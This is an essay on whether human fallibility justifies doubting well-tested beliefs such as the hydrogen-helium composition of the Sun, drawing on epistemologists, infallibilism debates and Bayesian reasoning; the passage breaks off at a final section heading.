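# Universal and Ordinary Scepticism: Does Being Fallible Give Us Reason to Doubt Well-Tested Beliefs?

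## What separates universal scepticism from ordinary scepticism?

In everyday speech, scepticism is reluctance to believe some particular thing, such as a rumour or an expenses claim. In epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and the reasons for belief, the word can also mean the much broader view that people lack knowledge, or lack good reasons, across whole classes of belief or across all of them. The Greek *skeptikós* meant an inquirer (Echeverri 2025, *Skepticism*), and ancient sceptics practised suspending judgement as a way of life. René Descartes and David Hume gave sceptical arguments new forms in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Philosophers now mostly study these arguments as paradoxes, in which plausible premises lead to an absurd conclusion, and try to work out which premise to give up.

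Almost everyone accepts that people make mistakes, but philosophers disagree about what follows from this, particularly for beliefs that have already passed many tests.

"You could be wrong" applies both to a clerk who has added a column of sixty figures once, at the end of a long day, and to astronomers who hold that the Sun is mostly hydrogen and helium. The clerk can add the column again from the bottom up or ask a colleague to check it. It is much less clear what an astronomer should do. She might ask which measurement the speaker doubts. If the answer is "none in particular, but people do make mistakes", she has nothing to recheck that other astronomers have not already rechecked by more than one method.

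Amarsi and Grevesse (2026), in *Solar chemical composition*, put hydrogen at 73.5 per cent of the mass of the Sun's outer envelope, helium at 25.1 per cent, and all the heavier elements together at 1.4 per cent. (Fusion has turned some of the core's hydrogen into helium, so the proportions differ there, but the heavier elements still make up less than 2 per cent of the whole Sun.) Astronomers infer these figures indirectly. Each element absorbs sunlight at its own wavelengths, and according to Bergemann, Lodders and Palme (2025), in *The Chemical Composition of the Sun*, turning these dark lines into quantities always requires a model of the solar atmosphere. For helium, astronomers rely mainly on the Sun's oscillations, because at a certain depth helium changes how the gas responds to compression, and this shifts the frequencies at which the Sun vibrates. The figure of 25.1 per cent averages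 seven such analyses. *Helium Abundance of the Sun* (2024) instead uses a new technique to measure helium from the spectrum and reports 26.3 per cent, with a margin of three to four percentage points either way, which includes the oscillation figure. The particles that the Sun throws into space are mainly electrons and protons, and protons are hydrogen nuclei.

Astronomers disagree about the Sun's composition, but only about the small share made up of heavier elements. Bergemann and her colleagues put that share at 1.6 per cent and Amarsi and Grevesse put it at 1.4, a difference that matters a good deal to people who model the solar interior. On both estimates, hydrogen and helium make up more than 98 per cent of the Sun. Unlike the clerk's total, which nobody has checked, the claim about the Sun is a well-tested belief in the sense that it has survived repeated checks, at least some of them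 independent, that would probably have exposed it if it were false.

### Doubts that inquiry can remove

Peter Klein, in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* entry, uses an example to separate ordinary incredulity from philosophical doubt. Anne claims to know that the bird in front of her is a robin. A companion objects that its breast is too orange and that it flits about more than robins do. Anne can show that an objection is false, for instance by finding plenty of robins with breasts that orange in a field guide. Or she can accept an objection but neutralise it, for instance by pointing out that some of the bird's tail feathers are damaged, which would make any robin fly like that. Either way she relies on other beliefs about birds, as her companion did in raising the doubt, so ordinary doubt needs a background of beliefs that neither of them is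 doubting.

Philosophical doubt leaves no such background to draw on. Its grounds bear on every member of a class of beliefs at once, so anyone who answers them by citing one of those beliefs relies on something equally in doubt. Klein compares two films. In *The Truman Show*, a man gradually discovers that his whole world is a television set. In *The Matrix*, machines feed people a simulation that, when it runs properly, contains no clue that it is false. Truman's doubt covers nearly everyone he has ever met, but Klein still counts it as ordinary because evidence that would settle it exists and Truman could find it. So a doubt is philosophical only if, besides being broad, it leaves nothing outside its scope that could settle it.

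The clerk's case has the same structure as the robin's. The grounds for doubt are that the column was long, the clerk was tired, and nobody checked. A colleague who adds the column separately and gets the same total answers these doubts without showing that the clerk was wide awake.

The claim about the Sun once faced ordinary doubt too. In 1925 the astronomer Cecilia Payne established in her thesis that hydrogen and helium dominate the Sun. Henry Norris Russell of Princeton, who read a draft, wrote to her that so much hydrogen was "clearly impossible", according to Smithsonian Magazine. His doubt rested on specific grounds, not on human fallibility in general. Many astronomers then thought that stars shared the Earth's mix of elements, Russell had said something similar in 1914, and Payne's methods depended on ideas of the physicist Meghnad Saha that not everyone accepted. Further inquiry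 could remove these grounds. By 1929 Russell had dropped his earlier view and published the first comprehensive table of solar abundances, with hydrogen and helium as the most abundant elements.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has since revised its entry *Skepticism*, and the current version draws the line differently. Ordinary scepticism denies knowledge that everyone would gladly admit they lack, such as that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. Philosophical scepticism denies knowledge that people normally think they have, such as that the sun will come out tomorrow. The two distinctions can classify the same doubt differently. Truman thought he knew who his neighbours were, so the revised entry would seem to make his doubt philosophical. Klein's older test is more useful for the clerk and the astronomer because it depends on whether anyone can do anything about the doubt.

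Philosophers use a few terms to discuss such cases. To believe a claim is to take it to be true. A credence is a degree of confidence, often written as a probability between 0 and 1; a supervisor might have a credence of 0.9 in the clerk's total and something very close to 1 in the Sun's composition. To suspend judgement is to neither believe nor disbelieve a claim after considering it, as when someone asks whether the number of stars is even and sees that she cannot tell. Evidence is information that bears on whether a claim is true. A defeater is information that removes or weakens the support a belief had. News that the clerk was up all night is a defeater for the total, though a slightly odd one, because it makes the clerk's figure less reliable without giving any reason to think the true total is higher or lower.

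### Fallibility as a ground for doubting everything

A universal sceptic needs a defeater that works on every belief. Klein finds a very wide one in Descartes's *Meditations* (1641). On his reading, a proposition *d* is a genuine ground for a person to doubt *p* when three things hold:

1. If she added *d* to her beliefs, she would no longer have adequate justification for *p*.
2. She is not justified in denying *d*.
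3. She has no way to neutralise *d*.

Descartes's candidate for *d*, in Klein's modern wording, is "My epistemic equipment is untrustworthy", where the equipment is whatever a person forms beliefs with. The clerk's tiredness stops being a genuine ground for doubt once a colleague repeats the sum. It is harder to see what could neutralise untrustworthy equipment, since any check that anyone runs will use it. The three conditions don't require evidence for *d*, but Klein considers adding that requirement. Descartes can then offer his occasional mistakes as evidence that whatever produced him did so imperfectly. This evidence is rather thin, because it shows only that his equipment sometimes errs, which is much weaker than showing that it is untrustworthy.

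Owens (2000), in *Self-knowledge, externalism and scepticism, II*, argues that Descartes did not need dreams or demons to cast doubt on most beliefs. Descartes sets out to withhold assent from whatever is not completely certain, and for that, Owens writes, one needs only "the universal possibility of error, not the possibility of universal error". Even if each of a thousand sums may contain a slip, it does not follow that all thousand might be wrong at once. In Owens's own examples, the lighting in a shop may mislead a customer about whether the trousers match the shirt, and someone expecting a friend may see a figure in a swirl of mist. In each case the person has not eliminated some local source of error, which is enough for a sceptic who demands certainty. Owens reserves dreams and demons for very general beliefs, such as the belief that there is an external world at all. Bad lighting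 cannot cast doubt on those, because it can mislead people only if the world is roughly as they take it to be.

Klein reads the same pages of Descartes differently. People can often tell when their senses are trustworthy. For example, they know to discount the appearance when a straight stick looks bent in water. Past errors of the senses are therefore ordinary grounds for doubt, which other knowledge neutralises. Owens thinks it unrealistic to hope that anyone could eliminate every local source of error, and he is surely right. But this matters only to someone who already accepts that one must eliminate every source. Without that demand for certainty, the fact that our senses sometimes deceive us is only a reason for care in cases like the stick.

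### Scope and force

Sceptical positions differ in how much they cover and in what they require of a person who accepts them. The philosopher Michael Williams treats these as separate questions of scope and force.

The narrowest scepticism concerns a single claim, like the clerk's total. Echeverri reserves "radical" for scepticism about whole classes of belief, such as moral beliefs or beliefs about the external world, and "universal" for scepticism about every proposition. The current Stanford entry ranks three positions by scope, using historical names without claiming that these are historically accurate. A Humean sceptic accepts direct experience and deduction but rejects anything inferred in other ways, including most of science. A Cartesian sceptic rejects every belief about the external world, and a Pyrrhonian sceptic rejects everything.

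Whether Humean scepticism applies to a belief depends on the type of inference behind it, however well the belief has been tested. It applies to astronomers' view of the Sun, which they reached by non-deductive inference and have been checking for a century, but not to the kind of claim a tired clerk makes when adding up figures, because addition is deduction.

Sceptics also differ in force. Some hold only the theory that knowledge is impossible. Williams points out that such a person may think the problem of induction (the problem of justifying inferences from past cases to new ones) insoluble and still not worry about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Other sceptics actually doubt, or suspend judgement. Scope and force vary independently. A lecturer may deny that anybody knows anything, then pay a restaurant bill without adding it up. A supervisor who will not send an invoice until someone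 has repeated the sum doubts only one claim, but acts on that doubt.

Philosophers disagree about whether denying knowledge commits a person to giving up belief. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, it is plausible that someone who knows, or justifiably believes, that she does not know a claim must suspend judgement on it. Echeverri holds that scepticism about knowledge does not lead to scepticism about reasons, because knowledge may require more than good reasons. The supervisor's case is a difficulty for the Stanford principle. He may well deny that he *knows* the clerk's total is right, but he can still think it probably is, on decent evidence, and plan the week's spending around it.

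### Five conclusions from one premise

People who start from "we are fallible" end up in at least five different places:

1. No belief is certain.
2. Nobody knows anything.
3. Everyone should be less confident in each belief than they now are.
4. Everyone should suspend judgement.
5. All claims are equally doubtful.

In conversation it is easy to slide from one of these to another, but each needs an argument of its own.

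Human fallibility does not by itself show even that no belief is certain. Stephen Hetherington, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes fallible people from fallible beliefs. A person is fallible if she can at least sometimes form false beliefs, but a few of her beliefs, perhaps the belief that she exists, could still be safe from error.

To conclude that nobody knows anything, one has to add infallibilism, the view that knowing something requires support that excludes every possibility of error. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the word "fallibilism" in the nineteenth century for an opposing outlook. The word now names the view that a belief can be well supported, and on most versions known, even if its support does not rule out every possibility of error. In a passage from the 1890s, quoted in Okwenna's *Peirce's Fallibilism* (2021), Peirce traced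 his whole philosophy to "a contrite fallibilism, combined with a high faith in the reality of knowledge". He also held that real doubt needs a positive reason, and he counted the claim that some things can never be known among the errors that bring inquiry to a halt.

Whether people should be less confident depends on how confident they already are. A supervisor who is 90% confident in a clerk's total has already allowed a one-in-ten chance of a mistake, so he learns nothing from being reminded that clerks make mistakes. To have reason to lower his confidence, he would need to learn something more, such as that this clerk makes more mistakes than most.

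Anyone who recommends suspending judgement needs a rule for how much possible error is too much. Credences of 0.9 and 0.9999 both fall short of 1. If any shortfall requires suspension, we have to suspend judgement about both the clerk's total and the Sun's composition, and they have to defend that very strict rule. If only a large shortfall does, they have to say how large, and we can probably keep our belief about the Sun's composition.

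The conclusion that all claims are equally doubtful has the least support. We can't infer how likely two claims are to be wrong from the fact that both could be. A ticket in a raffle of ten and a ticket in a lottery of ten million could both win, but the raffle ticket is far more likely to. Similarly, the clerk's total and the astronomers' account of the Sun's composition could both be wrong, but only the clerk's total came from adding a long column once while tired. Anyone who thinks the two are equally doubtful has to explain why these differences don't matter. Human fallibility doesn't explain it, since it applies to the clerk and the astronomers alike.

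## If every belief could be wrong, can we still know anything?

The claim that nobody knows anything has a short argument behind it:

1. To know something, a person needs justification that excludes every possibility of error.
2. Nobody has justification like that for any belief.
3. So nobody knows anything.

Weakening the second premise to "hardly any belief" doesn't help much. In *Elusive knowledge*, the philosopher David Lewis (1996) is willing to grant that he has infallible knowledge of a few axioms, such as that a part of a part of something is a part of that thing. He is also willing to grant it for his own present experience, such as that he seems to hear clicking as he types. But if he knew only these things, he still wouldn't know what penguins eat, which he finds absurd.

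Kraft points out in *Scepticism, Infallibilism, Fallibilism* that the premises answer two separate questions: whether knowledge requires infallibility and whether we ever achieve it. People can combine the answers in four ways.

| | We are sometimes infallible | We are never infallible |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge requires infallibility** | Cartesian infallibilism | Sceptical infallibilism |
| **Knowledge does not require it** | Optimistic fallibilism | Peircean fallibilism |

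The sceptic's argument depends on the top right-hand cell, where knowledge requires infallibility and every belief could be wrong. Descartes thought that some of his beliefs could not be wrong, and most philosophers today deny that knowledge requires infallibility. Kraft warns that this denial does not show that anyone knows anything, because knowledge may have some other requirement that people also fail to meet.

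### Can a belief exclude every possibility of error?

In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hetherington describes fallibilism as the thesis that all beliefs are at best fallibly justified. However much evidence a person gathers, and however carefully she uses it, her justification is never conclusive, though her beliefs could still all be true. Fallibilism concerns how well our beliefs are supported, not whether the truth might have been otherwise. Australia might have had fewer than a thousand kangaroos, but that is a separate matter from how well we can justify our belief that it has more.

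Defining a fallible belief as one that "could be false" causes a problem in mathematics. Suppose the clerk's sixty figures add up to 4,812 and the clerk wrote down 4,812. Those figures add up to 4,812 in every possible circumstance, so the clerk's belief could not have been false. By that definition, the belief would be infallible even if the clerk was tired and didn't check the sum, or had made a lucky guess. Hetherington proposes looking instead at how the person came to hold the belief. A belief in a necessary truth is fallibly justified if it comes from a way of thinking that can also produce false beliefs, such as adding long columns late in the day.

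This leaves open how broadly to describe the way of thinking. People make mistakes fairly often when adding long columns of numbers but hardly ever when adding two and two. If we describe the way of thinking broadly enough, as human thinking, every belief comes from a process that has produced mistakes, but we learn very little from this about any particular belief.

The most general argument for doubting every belief comes from Descartes, who imagined an evil demon powerful enough to plant any belief in a person and make it feel natural. Descartes thought he could still be sure that he existed, because the demon could not deceive him if he didn't. In the eighteenth century Georg Lichtenberg objected that Descartes was entitled to say only that some thinking was going on, not that *he* was doing it. Whoever is right, nearly all epistemologists agree with Hetherington that few other beliefs,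 if any, could be as secure.

Whether an infallibilist standard leads to scepticism also depends on what it takes to exclude an error. One natural answer is that a person's evidence excludes error when it guarantees that her belief is true. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence consists of everything she knows. On his view, an astronomer who knows that the Sun is mostly hydrogen and helium has that fact among her evidence. The fact guarantees that her belief is true, so she meets the infallibilist standard and the sceptic's argument fails.

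Jessica Brown argues against infallibilism of this kind in her book *Fallibilism* (2018). As Michael Hannon summarises her case in *Skepticism, Fallibilism, and Rational Evaluation*, infallibilists can avoid scepticism only by taking on problematic commitments about evidence and what it supports. Such commitments look odd in the astronomer's case. If someone asked for her evidence about the Sun's composition, she could cite its spectrum and its oscillations. On Williamson's view she could apparently also cite the composition itself, which would not persuade anyone who doubted it.

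Kraft thinks that a view like Williamson's should not count as infallibilist. He defines infallibility using doppelgängers, because fallibilists and infallibilists can interpret words such as "evidence" and "rule out" differently. A person's doppelgänger has the same brain state but may live in different surroundings, and a belief is infallible only if the corresponding belief of every possible doppelgänger is true. Very few beliefs meet this standard. The astronomer's belief does not, because some possible doppelgänger has read the same papers in a world where pranksters faked all the data.

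The choice of definition affects how one interprets the debate. Stewart Cohen wrote in 1988 that acceptance of fallibilism in epistemology was "virtually universal". According to *Epistemic Fallibilism*, Brown found that infallibilist thinking was on the rise by 2018. This need not mean that philosophers are becoming sceptics, since Williamson and several other infallibilists whom Hannon lists think their view is compatible with ordinary knowledge.

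### Does knowledge require certainty?

Under Kraft's strict test, it is very plausible that almost no belief excludes every possibility of error. The sceptic then has to show that knowledge requires excluding every such possibility.

Descartes refuses to assent to anything that is not completely certain, so he rejects an opinion if he finds in it "at least some reason for doubt". He adopted this rule about assent for a particular project, and someone could follow it for that purpose without thinking that knowledge always requires certainty. However, he also writes in *Rules for the Direction of the Mind* that all knowledge is certain and evident cognition. Scholars often take this as a demand for infallibility, though Hannon disagrees.

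In *Ignorance* (1975), Peter Unger argues that knowledge requires certainty. He observes that it sounds inconsistent to say that a man really knew it was raining but wasn't absolutely certain of it. He also takes "certain" to be an absolute term, like "flat". Just as a surface with any bump on it is not really flat, a person is not really certain if any possible evidence could shake their confidence. Unger concludes that since nobody is certain of anything in this sense, nobody knows anything. *Knowledge and Certainty* (Stanley 2008) examines his argument in detail.

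Stanley separates two senses of the word. Someone is subjectively certain if she has the highest degree of confidence, and epistemically certain if her evidence gives her belief the highest degree of justification. Unger means the subjective kind. Stanley grants that his sentence sounds odd, and that teachers use this sort of oddity to persuade students that nobody can know a falsehood. However, he finds that certainty fails other tests that truth passes:

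- "Everything anyone knows is true" sounds trivial, but "Everyone is certain of everything she knows" does not.
- "I know that Bill came to the party. In fact, he did" sounds redundant. If the speaker adds "In fact, I'm certain that he did" instead, she seems to be telling us something more.
- We can say without strain that John knows something although, being cautious, he is only somewhat certain of it.

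Unger himself describes a student who fumbles and then unconfidently gives the right date for the Battle of Hastings, and an examiner who allows that the student knows it. He thinks we speak loosely in such cases, and that stressing the verb brings out its literal meaning, as in "surely nobody *actually knows* that a car is a Cadillac without being certain". Stanley replies that we can hear what is wrong with saying someone knows something false without stressing the verb. He thinks the odd sentences come from norms of assertion, which link certainty with what people may flatly assert.

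This is a good answer to Unger. It is a weaker answer to the claim that knowledge requires *epistemic* certainty, because the contrast between sentences about oneself and sentences about others disappears. Stanley himself finds "John knows that Bush is president, though it's not certain that he is" just as odd as the same sentence about oneself.

The saying "If you know, you can't be wrong" also leads people to demand certainty. Hetherington distinguishes two readings of it, which can be written using □ for "necessarily" and K*p* for "someone knows that *p*". The first, □(K*p* → *p*), means that, necessarily, whatever anyone knows is true, and almost everyone accepts it. The second, K*p* → □*p*, means that people can know only what could not have been false, so nobody could know anything about the number of kangaroos, since that number could have been different. Most epistemologists reject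 the second reading. It doesn't follow from the first, just as it doesn't follow from the fact that a widow must have been married that she had to marry.

### "I know it, but I might be wrong"

The sentence "I know it, but I might be wrong" gives fallibilists more trouble. Lewis thinks that to speak of fallible knowledge "just sounds contradictory". He urges even people who are used to the idea to listen afresh to "He knows, yet he has not eliminated all possibilities of error". Stoutenburg's *Skeptical Invariantism, Considered* lists this oddity among the apparent facts about knowledge that make infallibilism look like the obvious choice. Another is that nobody gains knowledge by merely probabilistic inference. Lewis gives the standard example, in which someone with a ticket in a fair lottery does not know that it will lose, however many tickets there are.

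Lewis calls both fallibilism and scepticism mad, but says he would choose fallibilism if he had to. To avoid choosing, he defines knowledge so that a person knows something if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, apart from possibilities that we are properly ignoring. Her evidence eliminates a possibility if her experience and memories would have been different in it. "Every" is used here as it is when a drinker says that every glass is empty, ignoring most of the glasses in the world. Once we start to discuss demons and conspiracies, we are no longer ignoring them. So people at an observatory may truly say that the astronomer knows what the Sun consists of, while people in a philosophy seminar who make the same claim speak falsely, although her evidence is the same.

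Dougherty and Rysiew, in *Clarity about Concessive Knowledge Attributions*, defend fallibilism more directly. They hold that "I know it, but I might be wrong" is often true but misleading. On their account, something is possible for a person if it has more than zero probability on her total evidence. Evidence seldom brings that probability down to exactly zero, so a person will often know things that, in this sense, might be false. But a speaker who says that she might be wrong suggests that she has some real ground for thinking so and that she isn't confident, which clashes with her claim to know. Hetherington compares G. E. Moore's sentence "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is", which nobody can sensibly assert although both halves may be true. The oddity can vanish where the context makes clear that the speaker has no particular doubt in mind. For example, a football fan can say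 that he knows his team will lose but will carry on watching just in case.

If this is right, it also partly explains why "You could be wrong" can seem a persuasive objection. Someone who says it to the astronomer suggests that he has found a problem in her work, even if he means only that her chance of error is above zero, which she can accept.

Stanley takes another route in a 2005 paper that Dougherty and Rysiew discuss. He accepts that "I know it, but it's possible that it's false" is a contradiction, because "it's possible that it's false" means, roughly, that what the speaker knows does not rule out its being false. But fallibilists needn't say that, since they claim only that a person can know something her evidence does not entail. A zoo visitor who says "I know that's a zebra, though a cleverly painted mule would look the same from here" expresses fallibilism without contradicting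 herself. Lewis would probably say that this still sounds wrong, since his complaint was about uneliminated possibilities, not about what "might" be so. But it sounds considerably better than "I know it, but it's possible that it's false".

A more recent proposal accepts part of each side's view. According to *Epistemic Possibility, Concessive Knowledge Attributions, and Fallibilism* (2023), the odd sentences really are contradictory in every context. On its account, our basis for knowing something need not entail it, as fallibilists hold, but whatever we know must be epistemically certain.

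Marushak, in *Nonclassical Logic and Skepticism*, grants the sceptic still more. Suppose that "I know that it's a zebra, but it might not be" is a real contradiction, and that it might not be a zebra. It seems to follow that I don't know it's a zebra. Marushak compares this with "It's raining, but it might not be raining", which sounds just as contradictory. If the same reasoning were valid, we could infer from "It might not be raining" that it is not raining, which is absurd. So when we cannot accept two sentences together, we cannot always infer from one that the other is false.

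He borrows a logic for this from the philosopher Seth Yalcin, who starts from the set of possibilities that a body of information leaves open. The information supports "It's raining" if it is raining in all of them, and "It might not be raining" if it is dry in at least one. No information supports both. But if it is raining in some of the possibilities and dry in others, the information supports "It might not be raining" but not "It isn't raining".

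Marushak's reply avoids the conclusion that we know nothing, but it doesn't restore our right to claim knowledge. Someone who accepts that the animal might not be a zebra still can't also accept that she knows it is one. To claim that she knows, she has to either deny that it might be something else or agree with Dougherty and Rysiew that she can know it is a zebra even though it might not be.

### Each belief, or all of them together

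Suppose, then, that knowledge does not require infallibility. Kraft argues that a sceptic can accept this and carry on. He starts from an ambiguity in "every belief could be false". Let *p* stand for any of one person's empirical beliefs, meaning those that depend on perception, and write ∀ for "for every", ◇ for "possibly" and ¬ for "not":

- ∀*p* ◇¬*p*: for each belief, there is a possible situation in which that belief is false.
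- ◇ ∀*p* ¬*p*: there is one possible situation in which all the beliefs are false together.

Even if each of our beliefs could be false, it doesn't follow that they could all be false together. In a lottery where exactly one ticket must win, each ticket could lose, but they can't all lose. Owens draws much the same contrast between the universal possibility of error and the possibility of universal error. Kraft shows further that most people's beliefs could not all be false. Someone may believe, for example, that there are animals and that there are no unicorns. If there are no animals, there are no unicorns, so these two beliefs can't both be false.

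A guarantee that some of our beliefs are true does not show which ones are, and Kraft thinks that the sceptic does not need all of them to be false. He considers a brain in a vat, to which a supercomputer feeds all its experiences. The brain truly believes that it has a brain, that computers exist and that it has fewer than seven hands. Its belief that all firefighters are courageous is also true if its world contains no firefighters. But it *knows* none of this, because its beliefs come from a simulation that has no connection with the facts that make them true. Kraft concludes that sceptical scenarios are possibilities of ignorance, not of error, and therefore restates the contrast in terms of knowledge. Fallibilists are committed only to the claim that for each belief there is a possible situation in which it falls short of knowledge (∀*p* ◇¬K*p*). The sceptic asserts that there is a single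 possible situation in which none of the beliefs is knowledge (◇ ∀*p* ¬K*p*), and the vat is such a situation.

The possibility of error is not in itself a reason for doubt, and Kraft's sceptic agrees that we may dismiss most far-fetched possibilities, such as that the zebras in a zoo are painted mules. She insists only that we must know that no *global* possibility obtains, meaning one that would affect every belief from a given source, such as perception. Kraft thinks fallibilists should accept this, given their reason for tolerating error. Peirce and Karl Popper thought we can live with fallible beliefs because further inquiry can expose the false ones. But a brain in a vat would also revise its beliefs in light of new experience, without getting any closer to knowledge of the world outside.

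A fallibilist might answer that inquiry will correct our mistakes as long as we are not in a vat, even if we don't know that we aren't. Kraft replies that a person could equally well believe that she is in a vat and add "in the simulation" to everything else she believes. Unless she has a better reason for one set of beliefs than for the other, her choice is arbitrary, and she doesn't know which is true. But the vat beliefs add a supercomputer that explains nothing the ordinary beliefs leave unexplained, and that may be reason enough to prefer the ordinary ones. Kraft declines to say whether scepticism is true in the end.

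Human fallibility does not support this sceptic's argument. People discover mistakes by relying on other beliefs, so a record of corrected mistakes is, if anything, evidence that inquiry corrects errors. The possibility of being a brain in a vat threatens the clerk's reading of the figures and the astronomers' view of the Sun equally, and it would do so even if nobody had ever added a column wrongly.

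### A sceptic who accepts fallibilism

Hannon wants a scepticism that people might actually feel, and he starts from human mistakes. He agrees with fallibilists that knowledge doesn't need conclusive justification. He quotes Hans-Johann Glock, who compares insisting that it does to claiming that London has no physicians because a physician must be able to cure any disease within twenty minutes. Hannon's sceptic accepts the ordinary standard for knowledge and argues that many of our beliefs fail to meet it.

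Hannon's example is Irena, who suspects that the death penalty does not reduce murders. She reads several academic articles, concludes that she was right, and can now give good reasons for her view. But she also has moral views about the death penalty, and Hannon draws on a large psychological literature to suggest that these probably influenced her. People seek out evidence that agrees with what they already think, and they scrutinise unwelcome evidence harder and remember it less well. They usually can't detect this by introspection, because a biased judgement feels like any other. Even if Irena has found sound arguments, she might have held the same view without them.

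Hannon argues that we should be significantly less confident in any belief that influences of this kind have shaped, and that a belief isn't knowledge if we have reason to be significantly less confident in it. Since we can't tell which of our beliefs these influences have shaped, we can't discard those and keep the rest.

Hannon discusses an objection that he credits to Alexander Dinges. Suppose that to believe something is to have a credence above 0.8. If the evidence warrants a credence of 0.75 and bias pushes it up to 0.85, the person believes something that she shouldn't. But if the evidence already warrants 0.85 and bias pushes her to 0.95, she is overconfident and her belief is still justified. Bias would then do harm only near the threshold. Hannon answers that if we can't tell how good our justification is, that alone defeats our claim to know. His answer depends on the disputed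 view, which he says he leans towards, that whether a person is justified depends on what she can tell from the inside. But the objection works only if bias merely inflates confidence in claims that the evidence supports. Someone who has read mostly one side of the literature may be far above the threshold even though all the available evidence would have left her well below it.

Unlike the doubts raised by the demon and the vat, this one applies to some beliefs much more than to others. Hannon expects it to affect nearly all moral, political, religious and philosophical beliefs, along with others that involve our interests or emotions. He exempts the belief that four litres of milk will last the week in a household that drinks a litre every two days. The clerk's total seems safe too, unless the clerk is adding up their own expenses and so has an interest in the result.

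But Hannon also says that his argument does not require bias to have shaped a belief, only that it reasonably could have and that we can't tell whether it did. This comes close to replacing evidence of error with the mere possibility of it. Much depends on how strictly we take "reasonably", and on whether "we can't tell" means by introspection or at all. Introspection won't show Irena whether her moral views have influenced her, but she could find out whether researchers with the opposite moral views have reached the same conclusion from the same data. Astronomers also have ambitions and favourite theories, and those who disagree about the Sun's heavier elements presumably have a motive to prove one another wrong, but they agree that nearly all the rest is hydrogen and helium.

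## Does being fallible lower the probability of any particular belief?

Hannon's sceptic asks people to be less confident, so we need some way of working out how much confidence a reminder of human error should cost them. Bayes's rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, provides one, and it is easiest to use with odds. A supervisor with a credence of 0.9 in the clerk's total thinks it nine times as likely to be right as wrong, so his odds are 9 to 1. When he learns something new, he asks how probable the news was if the total is right, and how probable it was if the total is wrong. The first figure divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and he multiplies his old odds by it:

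new odds = old odds × P(news | total right) / P(news | total wrong)

The upright bar means "given that".

Suppose a colleague adds the column separately and gets the same figure. If the clerk was right, she would match him perhaps 95 per cent of the time. If he was wrong, she would have to make an equivalent mistake to match him, which might happen 1 per cent of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 95, so the odds that the clerk is right rise to 855 to 1, and the supervisor's credence rises from 0.9 to about 0.999. If she gets a different figure, the ratio is 5/99 and the supervisor's credence drops to about 0.31. Learning that the clerk was up all night lowers it less. If clerks who get a total wrong are twice as likely to have missed a night's sleep as clerks who get it right, the odds halve and the supervisor's credence falls from 0.9 to about 0.82.

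Now someone tells him that people make mistakes. That is true whether the clerk's total is right or wrong, because people have made plenty of other mistakes. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 9 to 1. Strictly, a wrong total would be one more mistake, and so would make it more certain that mistakes occur, but we were already certain of that. The astronomer's odds, whatever they are, also stay the same.

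The fact that people make mistakes is different from the fact that a particular person chose to mention it. Suppose a colleague says "you could be wrong" to 30 per cent of people who have made a mistake and to 10 per cent of those who haven't. His remark is then a third as likely if the supervisor is right as if she is wrong, so she should lower her confidence from 0.9 to 0.75. If he says it to everybody, the ratio is 1 and her confidence should stay the same.

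### The error rate that nobody counted

All this assumes that the supervisor's 0.9 already allows for the clerk's usual rate of error. Many estimates leave this out, especially when somebody has calculated them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss experts who put the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that such a figure is really the probability of the catastrophe if the expert's argument is sound. To get the probability that the rest of us want, we have to include the chance that it isn't. Write *p* for the claim and A for "the supporting argument is sound":

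P(*p*) = P(*p* | A) P(A) + P(*p* | ¬A) P(¬A)

This is an average of two probabilities, weighted by how likely the argument is to be sound or flawed. Suppose an astronomer has an argument on which the Sun is mostly hydrogen and helium with probability 1 − 10⁻⁹. She thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does she has no idea either way, which she represents as 0.5. Then:

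0.99 × (1 − 10⁻⁹) + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.995

Her remaining doubt is 0.005, five million times the doubt her calculation alone would leave, and practically all of it comes from the second term. If better data raised the calculated probability to 1 − 10⁻¹², her confidence would still be 0.995. To become more confident, she has to make it less likely that the argument is flawed.

Scott Alexander's *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), published on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes the same point with an election forecast. If a website's model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, that figure is the model's *internal* confidence. But more than once in a billion times, a programmer will write a bug that ruins the result or a staff member will swap the candidates' names. A reader's *external* confidence that the incumbent will win should therefore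 be much lower, even if the reader knows of nothing wrong with the model.

Alexander argues that a reader who finds a flaw in the model should move back towards 50 per cent, roughly where they would have started without it, even if the flaw could just as easily have made the figure too low. Only strong information can move anyone far from that starting point, and a flawed model is weak information. If a deranged stranger reported that an angel had given the incumbent the same odds, nobody would accept the figure on the grounds that it might equally well be too low. Ord and colleagues add that when an estimate is already extremely close to 0, practically any other value is higher, so the true value has almost no room to be lower.

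The result therefore depends a good deal on the probability we would assign without the argument, and 0.5 is often the wrong figure. As Alexander notes, incumbents in the United States Congress win about 90 per cent of the time. If we fall back on 0.9 and give the model a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the resulting doubt is 0.001 instead of 0.005. In a lottery with a billion players, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion, and it remains so even if we have misunderstood how the lottery works, because we have no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else. P(*p* | A) and P(*p* | ¬A) are then equal, so the correction leaves the probability unchanged.

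Three incompatible claims also can't all have a fallback of 0.5. At most one of "the Sun is mostly iron", "the Sun is mostly carbon" and "the Sun is mostly oxygen" is true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The 1 per cent that the astronomer set aside in case her argument is flawed has to cover every composition the Sun might have, including hydrogen and helium, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. So a person who says "scientists could be wrong, so perhaps the Sun is iron" has grounds for only a very small credence in iron, and needs evidence about iron to justify a higher one.

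The correction matters most when people attach absurdly large numbers to their conclusions. Alexander quotes an online creationist who calculated that the proteins of a living cell would fall together by chance once in 10^4,478,296 tries, and who inferred that somebody must have designed life. Alexander accepts the arithmetic but faults the assumption that, without a designer, cells could arise only if the proteins assembled at random. He points out that if we are 99 per cent sure that an argument against a claim is sound, the argument can cut the claim's probability only by a factor of about 100, even if it makes the claim look impossible, because there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument is worthless and the claim keeps whatever probability it had before.

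### Correcting once

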